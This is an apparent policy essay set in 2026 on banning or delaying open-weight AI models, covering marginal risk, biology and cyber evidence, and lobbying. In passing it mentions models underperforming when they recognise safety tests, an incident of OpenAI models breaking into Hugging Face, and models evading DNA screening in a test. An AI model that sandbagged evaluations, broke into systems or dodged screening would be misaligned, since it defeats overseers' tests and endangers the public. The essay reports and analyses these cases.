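| Benefit of publishing six months earlier | Catastrophe costs $10 billion | Catastrophe costs $100 billion | Catastrophe costs $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | 2 points | 0.2 points | 0.002 points |
| $0.6 billion | 6 points | 0.6 points | 0.006 points |
| $6 billion | 60 points | 6 points | 0.06 points |

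Halving the benefit has the same effect as doubling the cost of the catastrophe, but the cost matters more in practice because it is much more uncertain. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Covid-19 cost the world economy many trillions. Preparing for damage on the scale of NotPetya when the actual damage is on the scale of Covid-19 is a larger error than overestimating the benefit tenfold.

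The added probability of catastrophe is also very uncertain and could plausibly be zero or even negative. If a model gives attackers nothing they lack, releasing it adds no risk, however large the possible catastrophe. If it helps defenders more than attackers, releasing it makes a catastrophe less likely.

Experience so far does little to narrow the range of risk estimates. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse is not evidence of safety. If open models had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be an 86% chance of three years without one.

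A critic could reply that this kind of calculation can justify almost any ban, even one on a biology textbook. With a $10 trillion catastrophe and a $0.6 billion benefit, an added chance of about one in 17,000 is enough to block a release, and nobody can measure a probability that small. But averaging can also understate the harm of a catastrophe, because it treats one loss of $100 billion like a thousand losses of $100 million, which a society can absorb far more easily. A reasonable compromise is to require evidence that a model would give attackers some specific help, and to accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is worse.

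### Marginal risk

The probability in this calculation is only the marginal risk, meaning how much the release adds to the chance of a catastrophe. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of intentional misuse, comparing open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as web search.

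*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of an assessment:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what publishing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against this addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

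In early 2024, when models were much weaker, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies had mostly not assessed the marginal risk clearly.

The result depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe compared with the model before. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, though together they have added a full point. A government that compares the marginal risk of one release with the total value of open models would approve all ten too easily. If it counts only the harm a model adds beyond existing models, it should also count only the improvement users get over those models.

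### The evidence in biology

The safety assessment in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the comparison matters. It compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models. One test has 100 questions about laboratory work with human viruses that biosecurity experts worry about. Expert biologists answering questions in their own fields had a median score below 31%, while all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam the highest. Reflection nevertheless concluded that Beam had only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons.

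That conclusion is plausible if it means Beam adds little to other open models, since the top five were within one percentage point of each other. But this narrow gap does not show that open models as a group add little to what people could do without them.

Answering questions is also much easier than making a virus, so researchers have compared beginners who use language models with beginners who have only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), both groups worked on biology tasks at a computer, and the first group could use several models over long periods. The group with models was 4.16 times as accurate as the other, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that found mixed evidence on whether models help with work in physical laboratories.

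Laboratory work takes manual skills that people usually learn by practice and that written tests don't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that hands-on studies are rare, and that earlier ones were short or had at most ten participants. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that models help a great deal with finding information and substantially with design, but that their effect on the whole process of making a weapon is low and uncertain. Even that estimate may be too low, because a model that recognises a safety test may perform worse in it than it would for a real attacker.

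These studies measure how much language models help beyond what the internet already provides, rather than how much open weights add beyond closed models. Open models that answer pathogen questions better than most experts are already public, so blocking another such model would achieve little. The marginal risk of a new open model depends on whether it helps with later, practical steps that earlier open models could not help with.

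### The evidence in cybersecurity

Cyberattackers are already using open models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that security testers developed to probe networks automatically, with a language model choosing the steps. The agency said attackers could work faster and more cheaply by combining these programs with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

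The attackers need little skill. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker asked an AI model to find a way in but did not tell it how, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw that gave access to a database. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that many groups do well enough with older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

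Low prices make it practical to attempt an attack repeatedly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far.

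None of this shows how much damage open weights add, because some attackers would otherwise have bought stolen access to closed models. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited only known kinds of weakness, and that good ordinary security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Open weights seem to have made familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent without making new ones possible. A government can subtract this recurring loss from the yearly benefit of open models without assuming any catastrophe. But it should not expect a ban on new releases to end the attacks, because many attackers use old models.

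### Whether broad access favours defenders

Defenders can use open models too. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. The technology companies that signed July's open letter claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

This claim has a good argument behind it in software. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. And in an emergency, they may need a model that no provider can block, as Hugging Face did in July.

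However, attackers can use AI with less supervision than defenders can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, who argued that an attack either works or fails, so an automated system can keep trying until it succeeds. Defence has no such clear signal, and a hasty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step. When Chismon wrote this in September, software makers had been issuing repairs at a record rate since June, and attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC was reporting that rise. Broad access may therefore favour attackers at first, even if it eventually favours defenders.

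Biology could favour attackers for much longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in the company's reply to the letter that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei cites the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, but most of the world waited longer for a dose. A model might speed up vaccine design, which was already quick, but it would do much less to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery.

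Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants tests before release to determine which side gains. The argument also depends on models largely replacing laboratory skill, which the trials so far do not show. And governments can prepare some defences before they know which virus to expect, such as by stockpiling masks and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

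Screening has weaknesses of its own. In one of Reflection's tests, models tried to disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. Kimi K3 scored 46.2% on average and Beam 27.9%. The test used only ten sequences and nobody ordered any DNA, so it does not show that the models could fool a real supplier.

### Publishing later instead of never

If defenders mainly need time, a government can delay a release instead of banning it. The developer could first give vetted defenders hosted access to the model, which they would use to find flaws. Suppliers would then write fixes, and customers would install them before the weights became public. The adaptation period, between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability, is useful only if people use it to prepare.

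Closed models already provide such a period, because open ones take months to catch up. AISI estimated the gap in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Most of AISI's 2025 tests had shown a gap of six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

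The July estimate is approximate. AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The gap varies by task. In the British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 fell far short when it had to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still outperformed GLM-5.2. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large advance in April. Zhipu's newest model apparently matched it by September, within the estimated range.

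A delay costs less than a ban, but often more than you would expect from its length, because a model is most valuable when it is new. Suppose a hypothetical model is worth $100 million a month to its users in its first year and $50 million a month in its second, after which better models replace it. A ban costs users $1.8 billion. A six-month delay costs them $600 million, which is a third of the total value even though the delay covers only a quarter of the two years.

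Now suppose that publishing the model immediately would add one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, and that six months of repairs could cut this to 0.2 points:

| | Value to users | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $1.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Publish in six months, after repairs | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
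| Publish in six months, without repairs | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The delay is worthwhile if defenders make the repairs, because it then lowers the probability by 0.8 points, and a reduction of 0.6 points is enough to offset what is lost by waiting. If they don't make the repairs, delaying is worse than publishing at once.

A delay also gains little if an equally capable open model is or soon will be available, for instance from China. Hedlin argues that the world would be less safe if America withdrew completely from open models, because the Chinese models that replaced American ones may be more dangerous. A delay is also less useful when the developer is well behind the leaders, because defenders have already had months to work with closed models of the same ability. Holding back a model is most useful when it would be the first to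 make a dangerous ability public.

Some defenders will not use the extra time. Organisations should already have repaired the weaknesses described in the NCSC's report, and a hospital that has ignored a repair for two years will probably ignore it for another six months. A government that orders a delay may therefore need to pay for repairs or require them.

If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, officials would have to either withhold the weights for years, by which time the model would have lost most of its value, or require the developer to publish a version without the dangerous ability.

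## Who pays for restrictions and who opposes them

A restriction can do more good than harm and still fail politically, because the people it harms are often easier to organise than the people it protects. A start-up that builds its product on an open model can work out what a ban would cost it, while patients whose hospital escaped an attack because of the ban will never know that it helped them.

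### Organised losers and unknown beneficiaries

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban costs 1,000 companies $1 million a year each and saves 100 million people an average of $20 a year in losses from cyberattacks. The ban saves $2 billion a year and costs $1 billion. But each company has a good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $20. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones.

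The same argument applies to the many people who use open models. If 50 million people would each lose $10 a year without open models, they would be about as hard to organise as the people at risk of attack. Broad use creates strong opposition to restrictions mainly when some companies earn a little from each of many users, for example by hosting models, selling chips or building products on top of models. Similarly, software makers and banks lobbied against encryption controls in the 1990s more than online shoppers did.

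On 12 July, Lambert (2026) worried in *6 months to live for open models* that open models had no "central economic champion" and that closed developers lobbied far more effectively. Lambert expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay the strongest open models within six months. Lambert also urged everyone outside the leading laboratories to form a coalition, and one appeared 12 days later.

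### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a well-known ranking for website coding, replacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The White House had reportedly already been discussing an order on open models, but the release made the question urgent. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that officials wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead. The options included trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*.

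On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its signatories made four main arguments:

- Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task.
- Open models create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, which lowers prices.
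- Customers keep control of their data and don't become dependent on one provider.
- Defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can examine.

The letter's signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They asked the government to pay for computing and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter contains no estimate of the benefits or the risks, and it never mentions China, although a possible ban on Chinese models had prompted it.

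The first version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, and the later list in Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) has 273. The signatories are nearly all technology companies and their investors. The letter promises benefits to factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, but apparently no hospital, school or farm signed it. This fits Olson's argument, because the companies that sell the technology organised first.

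Most signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Forlini points out that users of those models could become Nvidia's main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Meta and Mistral have published weights, and Reflection, which had not released a model by mid-July, planned to build its business on open models. Replit, which sells AI coding tools, pays to use other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". These companies are believable when they say that a ban would cost them money, but their claim that open models favour defenders needs independent evidence, which so far is mixed.

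### Firms that could gain from a ban

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems. With cheaper rivals restricted, closed developers could raise prices or win back customers, and each would get a large share of the gain because there are only a few of them.

But Google and OpenAI, two of the largest closed developers, joined the other side. They stayed out at first and signed the weekend after the letter's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models companies may sell. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, a few weeks after the June order forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. Both companies also publish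 some open models, and Google rents out computers that run other developers' open models.

The two companies gave up little by signing, since the letter left room for legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". A signature also doesn't commit everyone at a company: Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argued the same month that open models discourage investment. Still, their signing contradicts the simple theory that every closed developer campaigns for a ban.

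### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei described two main fears. One was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger would not depend on whether the government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. The other fear was that criminals or terrorists would use powerful models in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would behave dangerously. Open weights can increase this second risk, but Amodei argued that stopping American businesses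 from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Anthropic instead supports three measures:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on huge numbers of answers from a rival's. Amodei wrote that this takes much less computing than training from scratch, and so partly defeats the limits on chips.
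3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Amodei thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate out of its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

The first two measures would mostly burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and chip controls also reduce Nvidia's sales. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, though they could be harder on open developers, who cannot add a filter if testers find a problem after release. Anthropic would therefore probably gain from its programme, but that does not show that the programme is wrong or insincere, since a company worried only about safety might propose the same measures.

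Lambert, writing before the statement, called the campaign against distillation "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules in its favour. Interconnects AI, where Lambert writes, later signed the letter. Lambert argued that if Anthropic's models are as powerful as it says, it should be able to stop people from copying them through its own service. This is a fair challenge, because a provider that cannot prevent distillation is also spreading dangerous abilities. Anthropic has since done part of what Lambert asked. Zhou reports that in October it stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

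### When the harm becomes visible

The people a restriction protects become easier to organise after a disaster, because they then know who they are. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Because the incident involved closed models, it strengthened the case for controlling laboratories, not for restricting open weights.

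In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The committees called this an early warning, but the United States had not imposed a ban by early December.

A worse event might well have a different effect. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles, and they later bought back more than 600,000 guns. Gun owners were numerous and organised but could not prevent the ban. If investigators traced a deadly epidemic to an open model, technology companies would probably struggle to prevent a ban on new releases. But the government could not buy back the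 copies already in circulation, so a ban prompted by a disaster might come too late to prevent the next one.

### American policy from August to December

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing advanced models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt. The framework carries out a June executive order that lets officials examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open models might still face review if they made a breakthrough.

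The exemption came 11 days after the letter, but this is weak evidence that the letter caused it. Lambert quotes a report that Reflection had asked for exemptions at an earlier meeting about the testing programme. Officials also gave up little, because no American open model was then near the lead and the tests are voluntary. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government still had not published the framework in October, which left its coverage unclear.

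Supporters of open weights got only part of what they wanted. The White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

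Proposals against Chinese models, such as the China FIREWALL Act and the Senate's defence bill, focused on government use. In November the House committees went further. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and called for an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees had examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. DoorDash is the only one of the three on the letter's list.

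These measures are politically easier than a general ban. A federal contractor would have to replace a Chinese model, but a shop could keep using one, and American developers would gain customers. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects users to overlook security to save money, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them. A power company that picks a cheaper, insecure model keeps all the savings, while its customers suffer much of the harm from a blackout.

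On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was telling lawmakers that companies across the economy benefit from the lower cost of open models.

### Countries that want their own models

Foreign governments also lose from restrictions on weights, though they have no vote on US policy. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI, up from one in January 2023. Most are for data centres or access to computing. Of the projects that build models and disclose what they started from, most fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model. Three fifths of those foreign models were American, and Meta's Llama was the most common.

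In an earlier count of 40 model projects that had disclosed their method, 19 used an existing open model, 17 trained one from scratch and 4 did both, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's creators. CNAS says more countries are now training from scratch because they fear that foreign suppliers will cut them off. The resulting models are much weaker than the leading ones but can be good enough for some jobs. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted a Swiss model to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

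The June order on Anthropic's models made the fear of a cut-off more reasonable, and China may now raise a similar fear. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that on 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover some models deployed abroad but not access through a hosted service. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights that would affect foreign governments and companies. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can.

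Open weights therefore reduce dependence but don't end it. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) argues that China gives models away to sell the products and services around them, as Huawei did in telecommunications. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. But while a hosted service can be cut off in an afternoon, a downloaded model keeps working even if its supplier becomes hostile. The supplier can withhold the next version, but the user has months or years to find a replacement.

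A broad American ban on publishing weights would push these governments toward Chinese models or weaker ones of their own. American companies can cite that prospect when they lobby, much as they cited foreign competition in the 1990s.

### The encryption coalition and the AI coalition

The 1990s campaign against encryption controls and the current campaign for open weights share some members and arguments. The Business Software Alliance, which defended open weights in December, also forecast the cost of encryption controls in the 1990s. Campaigners still favour very large totals, such as the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software that the Open Source Initiative cites. The Cato Institute once called encryption controls futile because the code was already abroad. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only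 determines who can use it easily.

The AI coalition formed within days, before the government had imposed any restrictions, whereas companies fought the encryption rules for most of a decade. But the AI coalition is in a weaker position. The encryption controls hurt almost every American company that sold software abroad, while restrictions on open weights would help some American companies at the expense of others. Encryption companies also wanted to sell American products to foreigners, which is easier to present as patriotic than buying from Chinese rivals. Civil-liberties groups were prominent in the earlier campaign, but the July letter is almost entirely a business document.

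Officials who favor restricting model weights can also make a stronger public case than those who wanted to restrict encryption in the 1990s, when much of the evidence that encryption harmed intelligence work was classified. Attacks with AI models are often public, and the victims can testify.

### Whether broad use predicts which restrictions last

If broad use alone made restrictions short-lived, permanent bans on widely used things would be rare. But several have lasted for decades:

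| Restriction | Who used the thing | Legal substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States, 1920 | A large share of adults | Few | Repealed in 1933 |
| Exports of strong encryption, United States | Banks, shops and software buyers | Weak encryption | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons, worldwide, from 1987 | Nearly everyone with a refrigerator | Other gases, within a few years | Still in force |
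| Semi-automatic rifles, Australia, 1996 | Hundreds of thousands of owners | Other guns, and compensation | Still in force |

Chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, had a huge number of users because they cooled food, propelled hairspray and cleaned electronics. The ban on them survived because people could buy a refrigerator that worked just as well, and because the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Drinkers during Prohibition and companies that needed strong encryption had no comparable alternative.

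These four cases are hand-picked and prove little, but they suggest that the quality of the substitute matters more than the number of uses. Compensation also helps. Congress paid to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, which gave small carriers less reason to resist. The Fable 5 order shows that having substitutes does not guarantee that a restriction will last. Most customers could fall back on older models, but the government still lifted the order once Anthropic had made commitments.

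Broad use helps predict how much resistance a restriction will meet, particularly if many companies earn money from what is being restricted, but it is less useful for predicting which side will win. A ban on Chinese models in federal agencies could last for years if American models do the same work at a tolerable price. A ban on all open weights would be much harder to sustain, because hospitals with confidential records and firms that have adapted their own models would have no good replacement. The companies that supply them have also already shown they can organise quickly.
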